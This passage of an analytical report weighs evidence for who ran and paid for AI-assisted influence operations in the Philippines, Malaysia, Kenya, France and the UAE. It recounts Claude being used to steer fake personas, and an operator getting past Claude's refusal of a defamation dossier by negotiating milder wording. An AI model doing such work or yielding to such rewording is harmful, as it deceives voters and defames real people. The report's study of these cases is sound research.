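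The dispute returned to the reasons for the annulment in November 2026, when AUR, now in opposition, published a 432-page report on it. Dan answered a few days later that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, as Popescu (2026) reported in *Nicușor Dan*. Within hours he clarified that the decision had not rested "directly" on Russian interference, but that this did not mean there had been no attempts, according to a second article by Popescu. The distinction is sound, because undeclared spending breaks the rules whoever the money came from, but much of the press had explained the annulment very differently since 2024.

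*Nicușor Dan* (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Dan said his own promised report would describe Georgescu's connections with Russia. Prosecutors have opened a criminal file on the annulment itself after 600 complaints, according to *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026). Georgescu's own trial began in September. Prosecutors accuse him of discussing a plan to turn protests in Bucharest violent after the court's decision, according to *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (Mediafax, 2026), so a verdict might not settle who paid for anything on TikTok.

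## Philippine marketing companies, 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI connected ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense, a public relations agency in Makati, Metro Manila's business district. The accounts had been writing comments praising the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., but OpenAI did not name a client. In October Reuters reported that another Makati firm, InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, had run fake accounts for the Chinese embassy.

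Marcos won the presidency in 2022 with Sara Duterte as his running mate, but by 2025 his supporters and hers opposed each other. He has moved closer to the United States and taken a firmer line on the South China Sea, almost all of which China claims. Sara Duterte's father, Rodrigo, courted Beijing as president. An anonymous attack on Marcos could therefore suit the Duterte camp, the Chinese government or both.

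### High Five, from planning to posting

OpenAI named the operation "High Five" after its five TikTok channels, many emojis and cheerful tone. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially ones involving Marcos, and asked which themes would suit a reply. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Finally, they used ChatGPT to write statistical analyses of the campaign and sales pitches for it.

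The TikTok channels started posting in mid-February 2025, as the campaign for the midterm elections began. All five posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts, typically with ten followers or fewer and no videos, posted the generated comments on them. On Facebook, the operators commented on news reports by mainstream outlets, using accounts that typically had no friends and had probably existed only since December. Most comments praised Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

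By OpenAI's count, the operation generated at least thousands of comments. None of those it found online had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to flood Facebook comment sections, but under one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN they generated several hundred of about 23,000 comments, or less than 4%. The TikTok channels did better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and view counts from under 100 to over a million, though some of that audience may have been fake. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Speaking generally about the operations in OpenAI's report, Nimmo, by then an investigator at the company, said that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*.

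### What tied the accounts to Comm&Sense

OpenAI wrote that the activity "was connected to" Comm&Sense. A year earlier, it had written more directly that STOIC "operated" a network. OpenAI did not state its level of confidence in the Comm&Sense connection or publish any of the evidence for it.

OpenAI did explain why it thought a public relations firm was involved. A minority of what the accounts generated was ordinary commercial marketing material, which fits a company with several clients. That mixture can suggest the type of business without identifying the company. In October 2025 OpenAI found gambling advertisements and other commercial promotion alongside the covert content of a Russian operation known as Stop News. It said this was consistent with a marketing company but didn't name one. OpenAI must have had more specific evidence about Comm&Sense, perhaps sign-up or payment records,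 or the firm's name in the marketing material.

Outsiders can't check the link to the firm because OpenAI showed examples of the comments but did not identify the TikTok channels. OpenAI's wording also leaves open the possibility that a freelancer, or an employee working privately, was responsible. The sales pitches make the firm's own involvement more likely, since an employee with a private project would have less need for them.

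Philippine coverage was less cautious than OpenAI about Comm&Sense's role. Cabalza (2025), in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*, describes the company as "among those behind" the campaign. *Rewriting reality* (2025), by the investigative journalism centre PCIJ, says the company itself used ChatGPT to mass-produce the comments. Both descriptions may be right.

Comm&Sense had not answered the Inquirer's request for comment when Cabalza's article appeared on 10 June. The agency says on its website, in *Numbers Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, that it has worked in public relations since 2005 and combines data with "street-smart instincts".

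### The missing client

OpenAI's only comment about a client was that the pitches were "likely for its presumed current client and any future ones". It may have presumed there was a client because firms usually write such documents for a paying one. High Five may also have been partly a sample of the firm's work, though running the channels and accounts for months would be a lot of unpaid work.

If somebody was paying, it could have been the president's office, his party, a candidate he endorsed or a business owner who wanted his favour. The timing of the TikTok channels suggests an interest in the midterms but doesn't narrow the list much.

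The closest thing to a government reply concerned a different allegation, made on 26 August 2025 at a hearing on the budget of the Presidential Communications Office. Congressman Paolo Marcoleta, whose father is a senator and known Duterte supporter, said a source had told him that the office paid 100 to 200 people 7,000 pesos a month (about $120) to react favourably to posts, and also kept about 76 video bloggers. *PCO denies paying ‘reactors, vloggers’ to defend Marcos on social media* (Amor, 2025) and *Malacañang doesn’t pay trolls, vloggers* (Malaya, 2025) report that the office's head, Dave Gomez, said it paid nobody to do this, that the people praising the president on its posts were real supporters, and that Congress could check the budget.

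Gomez was answering a claim about one office and its own posts. High Five's operators commented on news outlets' posts and on their own TikTok channels. A party or private donor could have paid them without using that office's budget. Even if his denial is true, it doesn't show who hired Comm&Sense, or whether anyone did.

### InfinitUs in the Senate

On 24 April 2025, before Reuters published anything about InfinitUs, Francis Tolentino, then the Senate majority leader, told a hearing that the Chinese embassy had paid the firm to run a "troll farm". He presented an alleged service agreement dated August 2023. Garcia's *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms* (2025) identifies the parties' representatives as the embassy's director of media and public relations and the firm's marketing director. Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded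 'troll farm'* (2025) quotes a clause about "keyboard warriors" who would help with an "issue management project". Manila Bulletin's *Keyboard warriors for hire* (2025) puts the payments at 930,000 pesos, or about $16,500.

InfinitUs called the agreement "at best, a forgery" and said it was unsigned, although Garcia describes it as signed. In the same statement, which *Makati firm denies running China troll operations* (2025) covers, the firm confirmed that it had received a cheque for 930,000 pesos from the embassy. It said the payment was legal and part of its normal work for clients that included diplomatic missions, and it denied ever engaging in trolling. The embassy also denied the accusations, Robles reported in the South China Morning Post.

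By May nobody disputed that the embassy was a customer of InfinitUs, but people still disagreed about what it had bought. Similarly, Twitter had known who Smaat's government customers were but not what instructions they had given.

### What Reuters added

Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against US interests in the Philippines*, published in October, is based on internal company documents, the fake accounts, and interviews with two former employees and two Philippine officials. The documents include progress reports that InfinitUs wrote for the embassy and an August 2023 contract that tasked the firm with "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X.

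One undated report to the embassy recorded comments that the firm's profiles had left on the embassy's social media pages. Reuters used the report to identify at least ten of the profiles, which had appeared in autumn 2020. One, called "Vince Dimaano", posted three replies in November 2021 when the ambassador asked Filipinos to share their favourite things about China. The profile also praised the Chinese Sinovac vaccine and shared negative articles about Western vaccines.

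The fake accounts were carelessly made. One used a stock photograph of a "handsome Asian man". "Vince" and two others had posted almost identical reviews of businesses, which Margot Hardy of the online analysis firm Graphika considered a sign of inauthentic behavior. Anyone could have noticed these flaws without the documents, but the flaws wouldn't have connected the accounts to InfinitUs or the embassy.

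In November 2024 the firm also told the embassy that what it called its "army" had spread a video about the drawbacks of the American Typhon missile system and run an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported a law strengthening Philippine maritime claims. Barbers's posts usually drew several dozen comments, but in late November they drew hundreds, many of them unsupported accusations of crime. The increase was a useful check on the firm's claim, since another contractor, Social Design Agency, had exaggerated in similar documents. But the firm's report gave no examples of the comments, so Reuters could not show how many came from the firm's accounts. Some may have come from real critics of the law.

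The former employees also said that InfinitUs had created Ni Hao Manila, a news and culture outlet that looked Filipino-run and posted videos favourable to China. One said the firm had bought fake likes and followers for the outlet. TikTok removed fake followers from the outlet's account after Reuters contacted the company. Meta removed the ten profiles and confirmed that they broke its rules, but did not comment on the campaign, so the removal doesn't corroborate claims about who ran or paid for them.

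InfinitUs and its owner did not answer Reuters' questions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing does not interfere in the Philippines' internal affairs and has no interest in interfering in Philippine elections.

The documents are open to challenge. Reuters does not say how it obtained them, and its contract may well be the one Tolentino presented, since both date from August 2023. If so, the two do not corroborate each other, and the firm's claim of forgery applies to both. A forger could have copied old comments from the embassy's public pages into an invented progress report. The former employees and the cheque, which InfinitUs itself confirmed, make that much harder to believe. The contract also can't explain what the accounts did in 2020 and 2021, so the link to the embassy in those years depends mainly on the undated report.

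Taken together, this is good evidence that the embassy bought the campaign and received reports on it, but weaker evidence of who in the Chinese government decided to do so. An embassy's press office can hire a local agency without instructions from Beijing. The evidence Reuters describes includes no record of an order from Beijing, and nothing comparable to Gambashidze's notes on the Kremlin meetings.

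### Why one investigation stopped at the firm

OpenAI had records from a tool the operators used, while Reuters had the firm's papers and sources who had worked there. A contract has to name both parties, but a request for 200 cheerful comments about the president doesn't have to name anyone, and the person typing it may not know who the client is.

The difference was partly luck. If an InfinitUs employee had asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report, OpenAI would have seen a reference to supporting "the Chinese ambassador's page". Comm&Sense's alleged operators did write their pitches with ChatGPT, but OpenAI still wrote of a "presumed" client. The pitches may have left out the client's name, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to publish it on that evidence alone. OpenAI was similarly careful elsewhere in the June report, where it said that a user in a Chinese operation had claimed in a prompt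 to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but that it had no independent evidence for the claim.

Reuters knew less about the accounts than OpenAI did. It found ten members of an "army" of unknown size, while OpenAI could match comments on TikTok and Facebook to text its models had produced, and saw the same operators try to return after the ban.

### Nine—emdash Line, and why slant is a poor guide

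In October 2025 OpenAI described another operation that commented on Philippine politics, this time from China. OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line", after the Nine-Dash Line that marks China's claim in the South China Sea and the long dashes in the AI-written posts. The accounts generated English posts that accused Vietnam of environmental damage in that sea or attacked Marcos, and Cantonese posts that attacked Hong Kong democracy activists. A few posts dealt with American politics.

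The posts about Marcos made allegations of election manipulation and drug use. An accompanying video was not made with OpenAI's models, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or otherwise altered. Most posts got little or no response, and OpenAI again rated the campaign Category 2. Philstar.com had independently found some of the accounts on X, and those accounts kept posting after OpenAI banned their operators from ChatGPT.

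OpenAI said the ChatGPT accounts were "potentially affiliated" with an operation originating in China. The social media accounts resembled Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, but OpenAI found no technical links. It did not name a contractor or client. It later saw a partial overlap between Nine—emdash Line and accounts covered in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

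A campaign's political slant is weak evidence of its origin. In the two OpenAI cases, the Filipino firm praised Marcos and the Chinese operators attacked him, but many Filipinos also oppose Marcos. PCIJ found coordinated accounts spreading claims that court rulings and impeachment efforts against the Duterte side were part of an American plot. A Manila agency working for a Duterte ally could have ordered much the same posts about Marcos as Nine—emdash Line produced. Praise for a president doesn't prove a Filipino origin, since DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) notes that Chinese Facebook accounts exposed in 2020 had supported Rodrigo Duterte while he was in office. Hostility to China doesn't prove it either, since Reuters found that the US government had used fake accounts in the Philippines to undermine Chinese vaccines during the pandemic.

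Operators can also take both sides of an argument. An operator in Nine—emdash Line attacked Hong Kong activists from one X account and defended them in replies from another.

Investigators can learn a little more from language, but mostly about the writers. Comments in Taglish suggest a writer who knows the Philippines, just as comments in Cantonese suggest one who knows Hong Kong. They reveal little about the client. InfinitUs's staff in Manila, for example, could write as Filipinos for a foreign embassy. The company is Chinese-owned, but its fake profiles did not show that. Because its operators were in Manila, the campaign would also fall outside Meta's current definition of foreign interference.

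The targets of fake accounts used to be a somewhat better clue to who ran them. According to DFRLab, earlier Chinese and Filipino operations targeted different parts of the Philippine internet. By June 2026, it had found one domestic and one foreign network commenting on the same Facebook pages, including those of the labour group Kilusang Mayo Uno and the League of Filipino Students. DFRLab called this convergence rare, but it would have been wrong to assume that all the fake comments under a post on one of these pages came from a single operator.

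## Commercial networks found through Claude, 2025–2026

Anthropic first described a commercial influence operation in April 2025 but named neither the operator nor a client. In September 2026 it reported four more cases relevant to hired work. It named a firm in two of them, LKM Company in France and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Istanbul, but identified no client for either. Anthropic traced the third to a Kenyan marketer whose real identity it does not know. It linked the fourth to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with high confidence, largely because the operator's own files mentioned them.

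### The unnamed operator of 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator with more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Anthropic classed the business as "influence-as-a-service", meaning that a company sells covert influence to several clients, often with opposed aims. The operator gave each account a persona with its own politics. According to The Hacker News (2025), it tracked each persona's attributes, past activity and the themes it was pushing in a structured, machine-readable record.

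STOIC had used a model mainly to write, but this operator also let Claude choose what each account did. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a given persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, based on the client's political aims. Claude then wrote any comment in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. If another user accused an account of being a bot, the operator's instructions were to answer with humor or sarcasm.

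The personas approached tens of thousands of real accounts, which may not have replied, and none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term engagement with moderate political views and did not need its content to spread widely.

The Hacker News reports at least four campaigns. Some of the posts promoted the UAE as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others targeted Europeans with messages about energy security or Iranians with messages about cultural identity. Still others supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in an unnamed European country, or praised development projects and politicians in Kenya. The count depends on how one groups these themes, and the number of clients is even less certain because one client can order several campaigns.

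Anthropic wrote that the spread of aims suggested a commercial service with clients in several countries, all outside the United States. This is a sensible reading, because few governments or parties would care about both Albanian and Kenyan politicians. Anthropic also wrote that the messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns, but that it had not confirmed this. The operator had to tell Claude each persona's political aim, which Anthropic could read, but could leave out who was paying for it.

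### LKM Company and its seventy newsrooms

In the largest commercial case of the September 2026 report, Anthropic found an account that used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The sites had about 70 matching X accounts, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on their posts. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents. It traced the operation to LKM Company, which it describes as a digital advertising agency based in France.

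Every prompt asked for output in a fixed, machine-readable format, with exact character limits and three to four internal links per article, so that the operator could publish the articles automatically. According to Anthropic, the articles were meant to raise the sites' standing with search engines. The operator signed them with the names of invented journalists.

The sites looked unrelated to a visitor, but Anthropic found that they all ran from a single deployment, which is one installed copy of a website's software on a hosting service. Many web addresses can point to the same copy, which shows each visitor the front page for the address they typed. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence of common control than a shared internet address. Strangers would not normally share a deployment, because whoever controls it can change every site that runs from it. Anthropic published the deployment's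 identifier and reported that it ties the network to one account.

The dates also fit. The operator registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts date from that June and July. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operator had adjusted the tone for readers in different regions, and X accounts spread the links at the same time.

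The timing alone would mean little, because real newspapers also publish nearly identical stories within minutes of each other when they take them from the same news agency. But these articles carried invented bylines and their slant varied by region, which a shared agency would not explain. Together with the deployment, this is good evidence that one operator ran all the sites.

None of it points to LKM in particular. The registrations suggest an operator in France, but Anthropic does not explain how it narrowed this to one agency. The most likely source is its records of who signed up and paid for the Claude account, but that is a guess. Anthropic also does not say how confident it is in the link. French-language outlets covered the African side of the report, as in PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, but the French press does not seem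 to have published a reply from LKM.

Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience. The operation probably hadn't built one, since most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement and Anthropic rated the network Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. Whether the disruption came early is more doubtful, because the September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had probably been running for several months.

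### What opposed slants show about who was paying

Anthropic noticed that the operator rewrote the same source story in opposite political directions for different readers. The operator also added political angles to stories that had none and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. The network concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the DRC, and Anthropic saw no single political agenda in that choice of countries. It concluded that the sites changed sides depending on "whoever was paying at the time".

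This goes further than the evidence supports, because Anthropic writes in the same account that it could not independently confirm which customers had commissioned the content. The payments are therefore inferred, mostly from the content's slants and the kind of company LKM is.

A party that wanted to win over Brazilians would not usually pay for articles that push other readers the opposite way, so it's unlikely that one customer chose all the slants. Several customers could explain the differences, but an advertising agency with no political customer could also write whatever each audience is likely to click on and earn money from advertisements or from selling links on sites that rank well in searches. The attention to search rankings would fit such a business. The Venezuelan accounts that sent Americans to copied Truthfeed articles may have been a similar business. It's also possible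 that one customer cared about one subject and the agency produced the rest as filler to make the sites look like ordinary newsrooms.

The network did not change sides on the DRC, which helps in choosing between these explanations. Anthropic found 318 articles about the country, and they typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. During the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts had some tie to the DRC, and its page of Congolese news was the most shared and popular account in the operation. An X account that presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" also followed several of the network's accounts.

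Anthropic calls this a heavy focus and suggests that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but 318 articles are only 3.6% of the total. Anthropic also says it found the account through ongoing investigations into influence operations "in the region", presumably central Africa. If so, its investigators were already looking for Congolese content and may have paid more attention to it than to other content, such as the Brazilian articles.

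Even if someone paid for the Congolese articles, their slant doesn't identify the customer, because a mining company that wanted the deals to go through would benefit as much as the government in Kinshasa. Anthropic found no evidence of government direction.

### BBS Bilisim and the Malaysian prime minister

The second firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, is a technology company. Anthropic reports "clear links" between it and an account that used Claude to build and run an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform was presented as a defensive tool against cyberattacks and disinformation, but according to Anthropic, the operator's own documents advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

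The platform combined several jobs that a campaign would normally give to different people. It used census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to choose messages for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, concentrating on race, religion and royalty. It also managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Each account went through a warm-up period to make it look like a real person's before the operator used it, and the software regularly renewed its cookies and IP address to avoid detection. The user could set how many artificial views each target should receive on a dashboard.

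Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of the sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. If a thousand accounts supplied them, each would contribute a thousand views, so the total would reveal almost nothing about how many people had seen his posts. The dashboard for another account, belonging to a senior government official whom Anthropic does not name, recorded figures in the millions. Anthropic could not verify these because they came from the operator's own tools. Social Design Agency's reports to the Kremlin are a good reason not to take them at face value, since operators can also show dashboards to buyers.

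The fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, is easier for outsiders to examine. Its operators registered the web address on 10 May 2026. They collected articles from real Malaysian news outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented names. They also republished material from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the attribution. This does not necessarily mean the client was Russian or Chinese, because these outlets publish a great deal of free copy that would be useful to a new site with no reporters, whoever was paying.

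The operators also prepared dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Anthropic writes that the allegations were made up and that Claude's research could not corroborate them. At one point Claude identified a dossier as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operator then negotiated milder wording to keep the work going.

Anthropic put the campaign in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Unlike LKM's articles, the campaign had a consistent slant, with views that would have helped the prime minister and dossiers that would have hurt an opponent. That does not show that Anwar or his party bought anything, since a supporter could have paid or the campaign could have been a sales demonstration.

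A demonstration is plausible because Anthropic found that the operator was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026) restated this as the operator having "unsuccessfully pursued" the contract, which is a stronger claim. Anthropic could see the operator's Claude account but not the regulator's procurement files, and an operator could win a contract without mentioning it to Claude.

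It's also unclear who ran the campaign. Anthropic writes that BBS sold access to the platform, and the headline of Koh (2026), *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, also describes the firm as offering a tool. *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026) instead describes a campaign allegedly managed by BBS. If BBS ran the campaign, it was a contractor like STOIC. If it only sold access, the customer entered the targets and was both client and operator. Anthropic does not state whether the person who asked for the million views worked for BBS or was one of its customers.

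### The denials and the stalled Malaysian inquiry

Unlike most firms in such cases, BBS responded quickly, posting a statement in Turkish on LinkedIn on 11 September 2026, the day after Anthropic published. The statement denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The firm said it was reviewing whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial concrete findings.

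A former employee could well have used the company's name, email addresses or servers, and "clear links" would describe the traces this left. But Anthropic also claims that the company sold access to the platform. Showing that would take further evidence, such as an offer or invoice in the company's name, and Anthropic has published none. BBS has not named the person it suspects. If it files a complaint, Turkish prosecutors could compare the Claude account's details with the company's staff records, which might make the two versions of events easier to reconcile.

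The MCMC issued a denial the same day, stating that the matters in Anthropic's report were not part of its functions or mandate and that it was not involved in any such activities or dealings (Haizan, 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) described this as a denial that the regulator had manipulated political sentiment, but Anthropic's claim about the regulator was only that somebody had tried to sell to it. The MCMC could be telling the truth about its own conduct even if it had received an unsolicited proposal.

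Malaysian politicians focused on the unidentified client. Azalina Othman Said asked who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served, according to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026). The Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a political party, and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). In October, Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Prime Minister Anwar's party, avoided a call in parliament for Anwar to address the allegations and spoke about the need for AI guidelines, according to Sheik Mazrul's *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (2026).

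The MCMC initially said it was taking the matter seriously and examining the issues raised, according to The Star's *MCMC takes Anthropic report seriously, reviewing issues raised* (2026). On 17 November the communications ministry told Ronald Kiandee, an opposition member of parliament, that the regulator was seeking details from Anthropic to establish who was behind the operation, Vila Camino reports. Six days later the probe had made no progress and the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic's response, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026). The government invited members of parliament to submit any further information they had.

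Malaysia's inquiry therefore depends on Anthropic, which made the allegation. Anthropic's records could probably identify the holder of the Claude account and help test the firm's story about a former associate. They may not show who wanted the prime minister's posts to look popular. Malaysian investigators could look for that person without Anthropic, for instance in party accounts or in the MCMC's correspondence with vendors. The MCMC is an awkward choice for that search because it would be checking whether its own staff had talked to the operator.

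### The Kenyan marketer with one template

Anthropic did not name a firm in the Kenyan case. A single user had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election and attacked Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The user chose the messages beforehand and relied on Claude for the volume and casual tone.

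The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. In one job, they had a promotional message turned into a batch of seemingly ordinary tweets, with a link in every fifth one. This work went out under a marketing persona, and Anthropic published the persona's names.

The person's disguised advertising for shops is better evidence of hired work than LKM's opposed slants, because it concerns their trade and not their opinions. Somebody who sells such advertising to shops probably sells it to politicians as well. Anthropic adds that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to manipulate public debate. This doesn't prove that the political work was hired, because a marketer with strong views could run a campaign on their own time with tools they already had, and the tweets Anthropic describes all favoured one side.

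Anthropic considered the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but identified no organisation behind it and found no evidence of government involvement. It presented no evidence that Wandayi knew about the tweets praising him. It rated the activity Category 1 because the tweets stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

Two phrases in the report could make this attribution sound firmer than it is. Anthropic writes that it removed the account "and the organization behind it", but also that it doesn't know who these people are. "Organization" may here mean the customer account under which Anthropic groups a set of users, so the word is not evidence of a company. In its list of trends, Anthropic also writes that in two cases a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work. One is clearly LKM. The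 Kenyan case is the most likely candidate for the other, but its description mentions only one person with a marketing persona.

Anthropic began this investigation after OpenAI told it about "recidivist activity", which suggests that OpenAI had banned the operator before and seen them return. The tip shows that AI companies can notice an operator who uses more than one model, but not that they reached the same attribution independently, since Anthropic knew what to look for from the start. The 2025 operator had also promoted Kenyan politicians, but Anthropic has published nothing that connects the two cases.

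### The UAE case and the names in the file

The fourth operation targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned as a terrorist organisation. Anthropic found one user running the operation through an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform built on Claude. The persona's setup included a doctrine file of standing instructions, which Claude received in hundreds of sessions. The file described the mission as an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

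The work went well beyond social media posts. According to Anthropic, the user did the following:

- managed about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts, which the user also funded
- created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real human rights group and published reports under it
- wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, with a rule that neither speech should mention the UAE
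- compiled profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and of prominent journalists
- compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the council, after they had criticised the UAE's conduct in the war in Sudan

Anthropic linked all this with high confidence to UAE government officials. It gave no such grade for LKM, BBS or the Kenyan marketer.

The 2025 operator told Claude what each persona should want, and the Kenyan marketer supplied a topic and hashtags. Neither task requires a client's name. The UAE operator's doctrine file, however, named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients, and the operator prepared several documents for delivery to them. Writing a briefing for a minister requires knowing who will read it. The operator also described the network's value in internal reports, one of which called its "independence" its "greatest strategic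 asset". Claude received the doctrine file in every session, so Anthropic did not have to rely on a stray remark in one prompt.

The file shows whom the user wanted to reach, but that alone does not establish who ordered the work. BBS's alleged operator wanted to reach a Malaysian regulator, and that was no evidence that the regulator had ordered anything. An ambitious consultant could likewise write briefings for Emirati ministers who had never heard of him. This is less likely here because a consultant without a client would probably not pay for 300 influencer accounts. Anthropic may also have unpublished evidence, perhaps from the account's registration or payments.

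The heading of the case goes further and calls the operation "UAE-directed". Supporting that label would take evidence that officials gave the operator instructions, as Gambashidze's notes showed for the Kremlin. Anthropic mostly describes work going from the operator to the officials. Anthropic also leaves open whether the user was a government employee, a contractor or an adviser. If the user worked inside the government, this was not a commercial case, which would help explain why the client was so easy to identify.

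Anthropic's descriptions differ on some details. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In its account of the case, it describes delivery as the goal and says it cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. It also calls the copied group Swiss in one place and mentions a borrowed Sudanese human rights organisation in another. These could be two groups, or one group with ties to both countries. The council broadcasts its sessions, so anyone with the draft speeches could check whether two people read them out, but Anthropic did not publish the drafts or the speakers' names.

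Anthropic rated the operation Category 3. Its account includes no comment from the UAE government.

### What outsiders could check

The indicators that Anthropic released, meaning concrete traces that others can look up, vary a great deal from case to case.

| Case | What Anthropic published | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| LKM | A sample of site addresses with their X accounts, and the deployment identifier | Whether the sites run from one deployment |
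| BBS | Site and server addresses, code repositories, fake accounts and a YouTube channel | Whether these belong together, and whether the code contains names |
| Kenyan marketer | Hashtags, persona names and pictures of commenting accounts | Whether the accounts posted similar text |
| UAE | A hashtag, a date and pictures of posts on X | Whether accounts posted matching graphics that day |

These traces can mostly confirm that accounts and sites belong together. The code repositories might also identify a person, because a careless programmer could have left a name in them, as in STOIC's exposed code. A name would also help test BBS's suggestion that a former associate was responsible. Fake accounts are a less durable source, because researchers can no longer read them once X suspends them.

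Press coverage does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings. Vila Camino attributes the description of the Malaysian network to Anthropic, and so does Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026), a Turkish account of the same case. Anthropic says that in each case it names the outsiders who contributed to the investigation. It credits OpenAI for the Kenyan tip and an outside research project for a tip about a Russian operation, but it credits nobody in the LKM, BBS or UAE cases.

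Anthropic had more evidence for its attribution in a similar case. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building both a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf and more than 255 synthetic accounts for possible later use. Anthropic attributed the work to "S2T Unlocking Cyberspace", or to somebody acting on its behalf. It noted that the capabilities closely matched those in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, after finding it in leaked files from the Colombian military. A rival could build a similar product, so the match does not prove that S2T was responsible. But the brochure carried the company's name three years before Anthropic looked into the account, and Anthropic cites no comparable outside document for LKM or BBS.

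## Chinese contractors in OpenAI's reports of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI linked a ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement. In June it described one Chinese cluster of accounts whose institution it could not establish, and traced another to an unnamed private Chinese technology company with government clients. That company's staff had apparently been posting cartoons that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Some US politicians were already claiming that opposition to data centres came from China, so it mattered who had ordered the cartoons.

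### How Chinese public bodies buy "public opinion" services

Anthropic could compare its findings on S2T with a leaked brochure, but people who study Chinese contractors can often use public documents, because Chinese government bodies advertise much of what they want to buy. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analyses about 3,100 procurement notices from January 2007 to August 2020 for services that track or steer "public opinion" (*yuqing*), which means roughly what ordinary people say about matters that concern their rulers. Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers in the notices of awarded contracts, followed by police bodies, but hospitals, courts and tax offices also bought these services.

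Most buyers wanted monitoring. The traffic police in Lanzhou, for example, wanted a company to search the whole internet around the clock for mentions of their office. Some buyers also asked for "Internet Commenters", so companies evidently supply some of the people who post on the authorities' behalf. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, some national, provincial and even county agencies wanted to follow opinion abroad too.

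A procurement notice records what a buyer asked for but not what the company did, and agencies are unlikely to advertise for people to pose as Americans. ChinaFile's *Methodology* explains that its researchers could not do first-hand reporting in China. The study makes it plausible that a technology company would do such work for a provincial government, but it can't confirm that any particular company did.

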